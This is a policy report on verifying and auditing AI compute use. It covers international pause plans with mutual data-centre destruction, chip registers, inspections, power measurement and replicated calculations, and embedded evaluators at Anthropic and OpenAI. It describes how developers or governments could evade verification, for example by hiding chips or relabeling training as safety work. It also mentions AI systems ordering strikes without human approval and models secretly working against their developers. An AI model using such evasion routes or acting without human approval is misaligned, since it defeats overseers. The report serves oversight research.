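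The problem is smaller for a short pause in one country. If compute triples in a year, the same estimate implies an explosion about twice as fast. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks accumulated compute matters less under domestic rules, which it expects to last a fairly short time. It expects an international agreement to last much longer, but not forever. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, points out that the last nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia expired in 2026 and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

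### Mutually assured compute destruction

Under Plan A, if the agreement collapsed, the data centres built since it began would have to be destroyed, along with their chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he wants a collapse to return the world roughly to where it was before the deal.

The US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada, within reach of the US. Each country could then destroy the other's data centres without attacking its territory or, the planners hope, killing anyone. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. If China caught the US cheating, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres in Mongolia. The US could do the same to China's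 data centres in Canada. The plan's name for this is "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

Carlsmith also thinks an agreement might benefit from putting data centres where other countries could attack them as a last resort if cooperation failed. Critics have raised several objections to relying on this.

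The threat would have to work extremely fast. If an explosion takes a day, inspectors who need three days to confirm a violation will be too late. A country planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, send troops to defend its data centres, or copy its best models elsewhere before the attack. Forethought proposes keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres, which would help stop it from sending troops to defend them.

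Even if one country could detect all cheating by the other, it might not act. The fear of retaliation that prevents attacks in a nuclear standoff would here discourage it from punishing the cheat, because it would lose its own data centres too. To prevent quick rebuilding, both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of their economies. A president would have to order this immediately, perhaps years after the politicians who signed the agreement had left office.

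China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario for 2040, it has 20% of the world's compute and the US has 35%. Each country also stores older chips that the threat doesn't cover, and China has 8% of these while the US has 80%. If both sides carried out the threat, China's compute would fall from more than half of the US total to a tenth of it. Forethought suggests that AI systems could decide to bomb without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the world's new industry.

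The threat also depends on other countries. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as merely convenient. Countries that host data centres or make chips have their own interests, and would bargain over sovereignty, access to technology and security guarantees. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the arrangement a stalemate and argues that the plan has no real procedures for making decisions.

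These objections are strong enough that the threat should not be the only safeguard. Forethought leans towards an alternative, which is to ban new data centres and chip factories at first and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If this turned out to be a mistake, governments could allow more chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres that already existed.

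A freeze on chips also has serious drawbacks besides disrupting contracts. Forethought accepts that growth through more compute is probably safer than growth through better algorithms, because developers could use large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow. Algorithms can also leak to secret projects. Carlsmith estimates that if algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a real pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments.

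## What can chips and data centres reveal about how compute is used?

Outsiders can already estimate how many AI chips exist and who owns most of them. If a developer cooperated, they could also count the chips at its sites, measure roughly how heavily those chips are used, and rerun some of its calculations to check its records. None of these checks would show why the developer ran a calculation, so a developer could pass them all and still describe ordinary research as safety work.

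Most of the checks are only proposals. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that countries could not yet verify rules about the calculations in each other's data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Researchers in this field mostly imagine a government that is determined to cheat, with help from chipmakers, cloud companies and developers. A regulator checking a company in its own country has an easier job, because it can usually trust some of these businesses.

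The table compares the main kinds of evidence. Stored chips sit in a warehouse, while idle chips sit in a data centre without working.

| Evidence | What it measures | Stored chips | Idle chips | False purpose | Intrusiveness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Chips made and sold | Counted, but not told apart from working ones | No | No | Low | In use, with gaps |
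| Chip register | Owner and location of each chip | Yes, if declared | No | No | Low | Proposed |
| Site inspection | Chips present at a site | Yes, at that site | During the visit | No | High | Proposed for AI, familiar from nuclear treaties |
| Power and network measurements | How hard chips work and what data they exchange | No | Yes | At most, training passed off as serving customers | Medium for power, high for networks | Instruments exist, but the analysis is unproven |
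| Workload records | What the developer claims to have run | No | Only if the records are honest | No | High | Proposed |
| Repeated calculation | Whether a recorded job gives the recorded result | No | No | Only if the program differs from its description | High | Limited experiments |
| Mechanisms built into chips | The code and data a chip processes | No | Yes | Only if the program differs from its description | High, unless the data stay encrypted | Some features on sale, with doubtful security |

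### Four things to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, divide verification into four checks. Suppose a developer declares 10,000 chips and a list of the programs it ran on them. A verifier, meaning whoever checks the declaration, has to establish that:

- the developer really ran those programs;
- the programs comply with the rules;
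- the 10,000 chips did no other large piece of work;
- the developer has no other large group of chips.

A developer that wants to cheat has to get past only one of these checks. If three of them would each catch cheating 95% of the time and the fourth only 30% of the time, a sensible developer would target the fourth, and the system as a whole would catch little more than 30% of attempts.

Some rules need fewer checks. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on the number of chips a developer owns requires only the last check, because it doesn't matter what the chips do. By the same reasoning, a promise to use a million chip-hours for safety research requires only the first two checks. A promise to use 20% of the developer's compute for it requires the others as well, because the verifier also has to know the total.

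### Production records and chip registers

A few companies dominate the production of AI chips. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines. This makes it practical to count chips at the factory and follow them to their buyers.

Outsiders have already traced most frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI could do this for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, though, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the chips.

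A chip register would close part of this gap. Owners would report which chips they have, where they keep them, and when they sell one. In a MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate a register as highly feasible and expect it to take less than a year. New chips would be fairly easy to include, since fewer than 20 factories make them. Owners would have to declare the millions of chips already in use, which nobody has tracked centrally.

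A chip register would be especially useful during a pause in training, when chips might accumulate in warehouses. Power meters can't detect stored chips, but an inspector could check them against the register.

### Which chips could a register leave out?

A register cannot feasibly cover every processor in the world, so it has to exclude most of them. Scher and Thiergart start from the definition in US export controls, which covers chips with high total performance, chips with high performance for their size, and certain chips marketed for data centres. Ordinary processors would be exempt. The best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues. An agreement would have to cover them, limit their AI performance, or accept the gap in coverage.

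Scher and Thiergart also consider exempting data centres that have only a few AI chips. Such an exemption was safer when a large training run needed one huge site. As developers get better at training a model across several sites, they could combine 5,000-chip sites for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart therefore conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

How small a cluster needs monitoring depends on the rule. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s would need about six days to perform 10^24 operations, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, while 16 H100s would need about five years. Monitoring under the draft treaty would start at 16 H100s, which suits its strict limit but would cover many universities and small companies. Baker and colleagues focus instead on projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

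### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the enforcement of an international agreement into three problems. Monitored sites might break the rules ("escape from the control regime"), new chips might go to unmonitored sites ("uncontrolled resource acquisition"), and existing chips might never have been declared ("hidden capacity"). In eight published proposals, they found 15 kinds of measures for the first problem, 11 for the second and only 8 for the third.

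For each problem, the researchers looked for an "enforcement breaking point", the size below which a measure stops working. They think oversight of declared and new chips would stay manageable as the limit falls, because inspectors could monitor each declared chip and governments could track new ones from a few factories. If those measures failed, governments could shut down a site or halt chip production. The researchers expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first, because small data centres resemble other commercial buildings.

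One researcher tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four of the smaller ones. This is the only analysis behind the 10,000-chip figure, and intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are of limited help, because a constant load of 10 megawatts could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine.

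The next table combines these findings with the time each site would need at 40% utilisation:

| Size of site | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Time to perform 10^26 operations | Chance of finding an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | About 10 months | 79 years | Very low |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 8 years | Low |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | About 10 months | Fairly high, unless somebody hides it |
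| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | High, and hiding it would be difficult |

Satellites could help to enforce a limit of 10^26 operations, but they would do little to enforce MIRI's limit of 10^24. Even for the larger data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion. They would mainly track chips from the factory and search for secret data centres only as a supplement, except perhaps for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

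### Inspecting a site

Site inspections need almost no new technology. Inspectors would visit a declared data centre and look for a random sample of the registered chips, and cameras could record any movement of chips between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses tamper-evident cameras in its checks on nuclear material. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, and that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

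Governments and companies may refuse that access because the same building could house military work or a rival's secrets. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive equipment now, so that later inspections would be easier to accept.

An inspector can see that a rack of chips is switched off, which would expose a developer that counts idle chips towards a promise. If the chips are running, the inspector can't tell by looking at them whether they are training a model, serving customers or testing a safety method.

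### Measuring power and network traffic

A power meter can show continuously whether chips are idle or busy. Working out how many operations they performed is much harder, because a chip's utilisation can be anywhere from under 1% to about 90%, and its power use doesn't rise in proportion.

Baker and colleagues suggest three ways around this. A verifier could:

- count the hours for which the chips were active and compare them with the hours the declared work should have taken;
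- estimate the number of operations from the power used;
- compare the rise and fall in power with the pattern that the declared program should produce.

To see how the first method works, suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and declares one training run of 2 × 10^25 operations. The verifier assumes that a skilled developer could reach 50% utilisation:

2 × 10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 0.5 × 3,600) ≈ 11.1 million chip-hours

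The developer has to explain the other 10.5 million chip-hours. If it achieved only 40% utilisation, the run took 13.9 million chip-hours, and 2.8 million of the unexplained hours were lost to inefficiency. But 2.8 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation would also be enough for four training runs of 10^24 operations. A verifier with only the meter readings can't tell which explanation is true.

Baker and colleagues accept that such measurements suit rules under which a small undeclared share of compute would do little harm. A 20% minimum for safety research might be one such rule. The measurements don't suit MIRI's limit, because the normal margin of error for one medium-sized data centre is larger than the limit.

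Workload classification uses measurements like these to sort chip activity into broad types, such as training a model or running a finished one. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a government tries to fool the classifier, but more feasible if the verifier has temporary access to the code and can learn what each type of work looks like. Baker and colleagues consider classification useful but too coarse to complete any of their four checks. Classification could help test a claim that 70% of compute serves customers, but not a claim about safety research, because safety and capabilities research both involve training and running models.

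Network taps would give a closer view by copying some of the data that passes between chips or servers. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to keep a small random sample or analyse the data as it passes. Taps between servers are easier to build but miss the traffic inside each server. Tapping individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced and secret equipment.

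Taps are also far more intrusive than power meters, because the traffic can include the model and customers' private data. A dishonest verifier could use a tap to spy on the developer or sabotage its work. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to inspect the designs, take apart a random sample of the taps and restrict what information can leave the site.

### Repeating a sample of the work

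Workload records would include the code, the data, the results and the number of chips used for each job. Some false entries might look odd, as in Baker and colleagues' example of a large AI company that declares $1 billion of weather simulations. To test a plausible entry, the verifier has to rerun part of the job.

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The verifier would take one of these copies, train it on the recorded data with the recorded code, and compare the result with the next copy. To check compute used to serve customers, the verifier would run a sample of their questions through the declared model and compare the answers with those the customers received.

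An honest developer's results may differ slightly from the verifier's, because chips round numbers and may add them up in a different order. Baker and colleagues identify six causes of such differences that arise when a finished model is run, and propose a fix for each, such as recording the random numbers the developer used. Training is harder to reproduce exactly, so the verifier would have to allow some difference.

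A verifier can check a great deal of work with a small sample. Suppose the developer divides its records into segments of equal size, and 1% of them are false. If the verifier draws 300 at random, the chance of drawing at least one false segment is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95, or 95%

The total number of segments hardly matters. With a million segments, the verifier would repeat only 0.03% of the work.

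The result depends on three assumptions. The records must be complete, because nobody can draw a segment that the developer left out. The selection must be random, so the developer can't know in advance which segments are safe to falsify. And the test must detect every false segment that is drawn. If it detects only half of them, the chance of catching the developer falls to about 78%.

For a large developer, even 1% is a lot of compute. OpenAI's planned spending for 2026 would be enough to rent about 2.9 million H100-equivalents for a year at $2 an hour each. At 40% utilisation, 1% of that compute is about 3.7 × 10^26 operations, more than three times the threshold in California's law. The verifier would need to draw about 1,100 segments from those records to have a 95% chance of finding a single hidden run of 10^26 operations.

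The third assumption is the weakest. A matching result shows that the recorded calculation gives the recorded answer, but the developer might have found a way to produce the same answer with less compute, or overstated how much compute the job took. Baker and colleagues list extra tests that would make such cheating harder, but warn that new forms could appear. Researchers have tried some of these tests, but only in limited experiments.

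Repeating the calculations also requires the developer to hand over its most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. While the developer works, equipment that both sides have inspected would turn the data into short codes called cryptographic commitments. The developer would later send the full records to the neutral centre, which would check them against the codes and repeat a sample of the work. Only the result of this check would leave the building. The codes would stop the developer from rewriting its records after learning which parts of the work the verifier had chosen.

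Baker and colleagues estimate that storing customers' questions and the model's answers for a month would add about 0.01% to the cost of generating the answers. Customers' objections may be a bigger obstacle than cost, since many choose services that promise not to keep their data.

### Mechanisms built into chips

Chips could also record their own work. A chip with a feature called secure boot starts only with approved system software. That software could then sign a certificate for each job, stating what code and data produced the result. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without seeing each other's information.

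Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with versions of these features. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test a model privately. A pilot between willing partners doesn't show that the chips could withstand a government with physical access to them. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing technologies.

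If the features already in use prove too weak, replacing the chips would cost $120 billion by Baker and colleagues' estimate, which assumes four million H100s at $30,000 each. Scher and Thiergart expect secure new chips to take at least two years to develop, then more than a year to make up most of the world's supply.

They prefer to start with a small security processor fitted beside each existing chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could confirm the chip's location by timing signals to servers around the world, or compare the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared. Development might take one to two years, and production and installation another year. The verifier would still need a register of chips, because it has to find the existing ones before fitting the processors, and an unpowered chip in a warehouse can't send data.

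The same technology could make a chip stop working unless it regularly receives permission, as Plan A proposes. Whoever issued the permission could then shut down a rival's data centres by withholding it, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### Sites that can only serve models

An easier way to limit how developers use chips is to make some sites unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry customers' questions and the model's answers, which are only text, but not the huge updates that groups of chips must exchange to train a large model together.

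Suppose the outside connection carries one megabyte a second. If the 128 chips produce 100,000 four-byte tokens a second, the answers need 0.4 megabytes a second, which leaves room for the questions. Now suppose many such groups try to train a model with 100 billion parameters, exchanging two bytes for each parameter after every step. One exchange is 200 gigabytes and takes 2.3 days. A run of 10,000 steps would take more than 60 years.

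Inspectors could check the speed of the connection without seeing any code, data or customer information. They would need physical access and continued monitoring to make sure nobody had added a faster connection. Scher and Thiergart think small changes to existing equipment would probably be enough, which makes this one of their more promising options.

The speed of a connection is also much easier to check than the purpose of research. Two inspectors can measure the speed and agree on the result, but they may disagree about the purpose of research that serves both safety and capabilities.

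A government that wanted 70% of compute to serve customers could require developers to keep 70% of their chips at such sites. Inspectors would then mostly count chips and test connections, but they would still need other evidence that the chips were in use and the customers were real. Developers could no longer move those chips between serving customers and doing research.

The restriction blocks large training runs but not small ones. One group of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation could pass 10^22 operations, the point at which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval, in a little over two days. It could reach the treaty's upper limit of 10^24 in about seven and a half months. The chips could also generate training data for use elsewhere, and developers may find ways to train with much less communication between sites. The limit on the connection would therefore need a wide safety margin and might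 have to become stricter over time.

### Six layers of verification

No single device can do all this reliably, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that together cover all four checks, so each could in principle verify an agreement on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features in AI chips | Chips certify the work they do | Security flaws that may be impossible to repair |
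| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data between chips | The best versions require redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Verifiers compare physical measurements with declared work and repeat a sample of it | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in private | A small, loyal group may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about the declarations | Staff may lie convincingly |
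| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Other countries may be unable to check it |

The last three layers rely on people instead of devices. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, which means that many people might notice a false declaration. Employees can also provide evidence about purpose that no instrument can. A researcher knows whether her team set out to study deception or to improve a product, and may have emails that prove it. This evidence could become scarcer as AI systems take over more of the research.

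The two largest studies disagree about how much to trust these methods. Baker and colleagues count each of the three as a full layer of verification, although they admit that its effectiveness is unclear. Harack and colleagues think such methods are too unreliable to be an agreement's main support, and value them mostly because governments can set them up quickly.

Extra layers of verification help only if they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it 87.5% of the time. But if all three relied on the same incomplete chip register, they could all miss an undeclared site.

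### How long would it take?

The studies give different estimates for different equipment:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chip register | Under a year, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Inspections and cameras | Possible at once, if governments grant access |
| Devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused work, according to Harack and colleagues |
| Security processor for existing chips | One to two years, plus a year for production and installation |
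| Secure features in new chips | At least two years to develop, and longer to replace older chips |
| Reliable rules for data-centre computation | A few years, if governments make a serious effort |

The estimate of several months looks optimistic. Harack and colleagues write that many questions remain open about the difficulty, cost and timing of their network-based scheme at scale. Baker and colleagues give no overall date, but expect that cheats could get around the three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Encouragingly, Baker and colleagues had a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but few of those solutions had been built or tested by experts trying to defeat them.

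All these estimates count from the start of serious work. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million of grants in 2024 for one family of devices and expected another $2–10 million in 2025 for related work. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent as much on compute about every seven hours.

### Does everything depend on honest declarations?

Every method that begins with a declaration can miss undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if inspectors can't find hidden sites, they monitor only the compute that its owners choose to show. A developer could declare 90,000 of its 100,000 chips, keep perfect records for those 90,000, and pass every check in which inspectors repeat its calculations.

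A verifier can catch a false declaration by comparing it with evidence the developer doesn't control. Chipmakers have records of how many chips they made, suppliers have records of whom they billed, and foreign governments can gather evidence with satellites and spies. In this example, sales records could reveal the missing 10,000 chips even if nobody knew where they were. This check could be quite strong for an ordinary company that buys from a few large suppliers, but it is weaker for a government that can put pressure on the suppliers.

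Tracking new chips would also shrink the share of chips that are missing from the register. A million missing chips would be 5% of today's 20 million, but under 2% if the world's supply tripled and the register included every new chip. However, the hidden chips can do more as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, a million chips two years from now will achieve as much as eight million would today. For this reason, Baker and colleagues accept that no system can prevent violations indefinitely, and see verification as a way to gain time for other defences.

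The verifier could confirm how much compute each project used and that the code matched its description, but better equipment will not settle disputes about intentions. Someone would still have to read the research to judge whether it deserved the "safety" label.

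## Who checks a commitment, and what happens if it is broken?

In December 2026, no US or EU law gave an outsider the job of checking how an AI developer divides its compute between safety research and other work. Suppliers know what they have delivered, and accountants check what the developer paid for it. Outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but mainly to look for dangerous behaviour by models. A developer that buys less from Amazon than it committed to must pay Amazon the difference, but there may be no penalty for giving safety researchers less compute than promised.

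### An auditor's reconciliation

An auditor would start by comparing the compute a developer had with the compute it can account for. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and its records show the following:

| Use | Chip-hours | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 14.0 million | 64.8% |
| Safety research | 4.0 million | 18.5% |
| Training new models | 2.0 million | 9.3% |
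| Idle | 0.6 million | 2.8% |
| Unexplained | 1.0 million | 4.6% |

If the developer promised safety research 20% of the compute it uses, whether it kept the promise depends on what it did with the million unexplained chip-hours. The records show 20 million chip-hours of use, of which safety research received 4 million, or exactly 20%. But if the developer spent the unexplained hours on training, it used 21 million and safety's share was only 19%. If it promised 20% of all available compute, it broke the promise whether those chips were training or idle.

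The gap may have an innocent cause, such as chips that failed or jobs that crashed before the software recorded them. How much the gap matters depends on the rule. A million H100-hours at 40% utilisation is enough for about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, which is more than MIRI's draft treaty would allow for any single training run but less than 2% of California's threshold.

To narrow the gap, the auditor needs records from several sources:

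| Record | Who keeps it | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Developer and supplier | How many chips were due, of what type and when |
| Delivery and acceptance records | Developer and supplier | How many chips were working, and from what date |
| Power meters | Data-centre operator | When the chips were idle |
| Job logs | Developer | Which project used which chips, and for how long |
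| Customers' bills and usage | Developer | Whether 14 million chip-hours is plausible for the service customers received |
| Research plans, code and results | Developer | What the safety projects were for |

Delivery records could explain part of the gap in this example. If 500 of the 10,000 chips arrived 45 days late, the developer never had 540,000 of the chip-hours counted in the total, which is more than half of the gap.

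Even if the developer accounts for every chip-hour, its labels could still be wrong. It could relabel a million chip-hours of training as safety research, so that its records show 1 million for training and 5 million for safety research instead of 2 million and 4 million. The total would still be 21.6 million, and every invoice and meter reading would still match it, because neither records what a calculation was for. To check the labels, the auditor would have to pick some of the safety jobs at random, read the code and results, and ask the researchers what they were trying to learn.

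Job logs are the most useful of these records but also the easiest for a developer to alter, because it keeps them itself. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool, so an auditor there couldn't tell safety work from other work by which building it ran in. Sending the auditor a sealed copy of the logs every day would prevent later changes.

### Who could do the checking

The possible checkers differ in what they can see and in how much they depend on the developer:

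| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays it | What it may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The developer, when it chooses where to buy | The developer, as a customer | Deliveries, bills and power use |
| Financial auditor | The developer's board | The developer | Contracts, invoices and how the accounts divide compute costs |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer | The developer, or the evaluator's own donors | Whatever the two sides agree |
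| Government inspector | The government | Taxpayers | Whatever the law allows |
| Whistleblower | Nobody | Nobody, though some laws offer rewards | Whatever the person's job involves |

Suppliers have the best records of how many chips a developer has, but they usually have no reason to ask what the chips are for. They will check on customers when their own business is at risk. Lau and colleagues report that, after criticism of chip sales to China, Nvidia announced it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. A supplier that broke export law could lose its licence to sell, but it loses nothing if a customer neglects safety research. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, so they might lose money by exposing a broken commitment.

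A financial auditor already checks part of the split. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must have an accounting firm audit its accounts every year. Anthropic's auditor has good reason to test how the company divides compute costs between serving customers and research, because the division changes the profit margin that investors see. But the accounts have no line for safety research, so the auditor has no reason to separate it from other research. Accounting firms also check non-financial figures, such as greenhouse-gas emissions, and a developer could hire one to check its chip-hours.

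Whistleblowers may know what a project was really for, but the law protects only some of them. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law, and a false entry in a compute log might not count as either. An employee of a listed company could also report to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases, but this helps only if the false entry also misled investors.

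### What embedded evaluators can see at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners working inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Under the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), they would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. On that wording, they could check a promise about compute if Anthropic made one.

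The first evaluator to get this access was METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. An evaluator could count safety jobs without this information, but it would struggle to confirm that "serving customers" meant serving real outsiders without seeing customer data.

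Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is on the highest of three levels that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators on the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. A compute audit would therefore depend on figures that Anthropic is especially likely to redact.

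This has already happened in a separate METR review, which began before the embedded arrangement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that between August and October, METR examined training and compute data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It had seen enough of Anthropic's compute data to be confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason.

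Readers cannot check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the nonprofit METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

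That argument is weaker for a compute pledge. A rival would learn very little about how to train a better model from the share of chip-hours that went to safety research. A developer and its evaluator could agree in advance on a few figures that the developer may not redact, and this share should be one of them.

### How independent are the evaluators?

METR says on its website that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its funding comes from other sources, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. It has also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but concludes that those models had plausibly crossed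 Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

The consulting firm Accenture has closer financial ties to Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to work as an embedded evaluator, and that the two have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Each of the two companies also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, another advance commitment that someone would have to check.

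Gyges, writing before METR's embedded access began, argued that even METR was too close to Anthropic and too small to be a meaningful check. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Six people is few for a company that had about 5,300 employees in September, a figure Mowshowitz takes from its prospectus. But six people could probably reconcile chip-hours more easily than they could find every dangerous tendency in a new model, because software can add up the logs.

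The most important objection for a compute pledge is that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. If METR found that safety research had received half the compute Anthropic had promised, it could publish that finding, but Anthropic could refuse to let it check the next quarter. METR could then tell the public that it had lost access. Whether that would deter Anthropic depends on how much its customers, investors and employees cared.

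### OpenAI's four evaluators

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

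The evaluators will mainly study the behaviour of models. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, assessing whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mostly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI describes the first assessments as focused on alignment and safeguards, and it has not announced any assessment of how it divides its compute.

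Apollo's terms could also prevent it from publishing what it learns about a mislabeled project. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, a researcher might tell Apollo that a project labeled "safety" was meant to improve a product. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and no document proved it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

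Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to be present during development, because tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders who check compute records also need to be present during the year, because an auditor who arrives after it ends has to rely on whatever logs the developer kept.

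Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety before the science can support it, because companies don't make standard claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Compute is better suited to auditing in this respect, since a developer and an auditor can agree on what a chip-hour is and count how many were used. They would still need to agree on what counts as safety research.

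### The White House accord and its auditors

Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company commits to having internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the whole system. The controls are meant to catch dangerous abilities and stop models from breaking into computer systems.

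After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors are to monitor model safety, but the published requirements don't cover compute allocation, so a company could meet every deadline without showing its auditor any job logs.

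The companies also choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore report clean audits that tested different things. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding. A company would not break the law by missing the December deadline, though it would break a promise to the White House.

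### Would the audit bills cover compute?

The draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in October would give outside evaluators a legal role. They would register with the Commerce Department, review each large developer regularly and report any imminent danger of the kinds listed in the bill within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts. Falsely labeling a million chip-hours would be unlikely to count as one of those dangers. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation.

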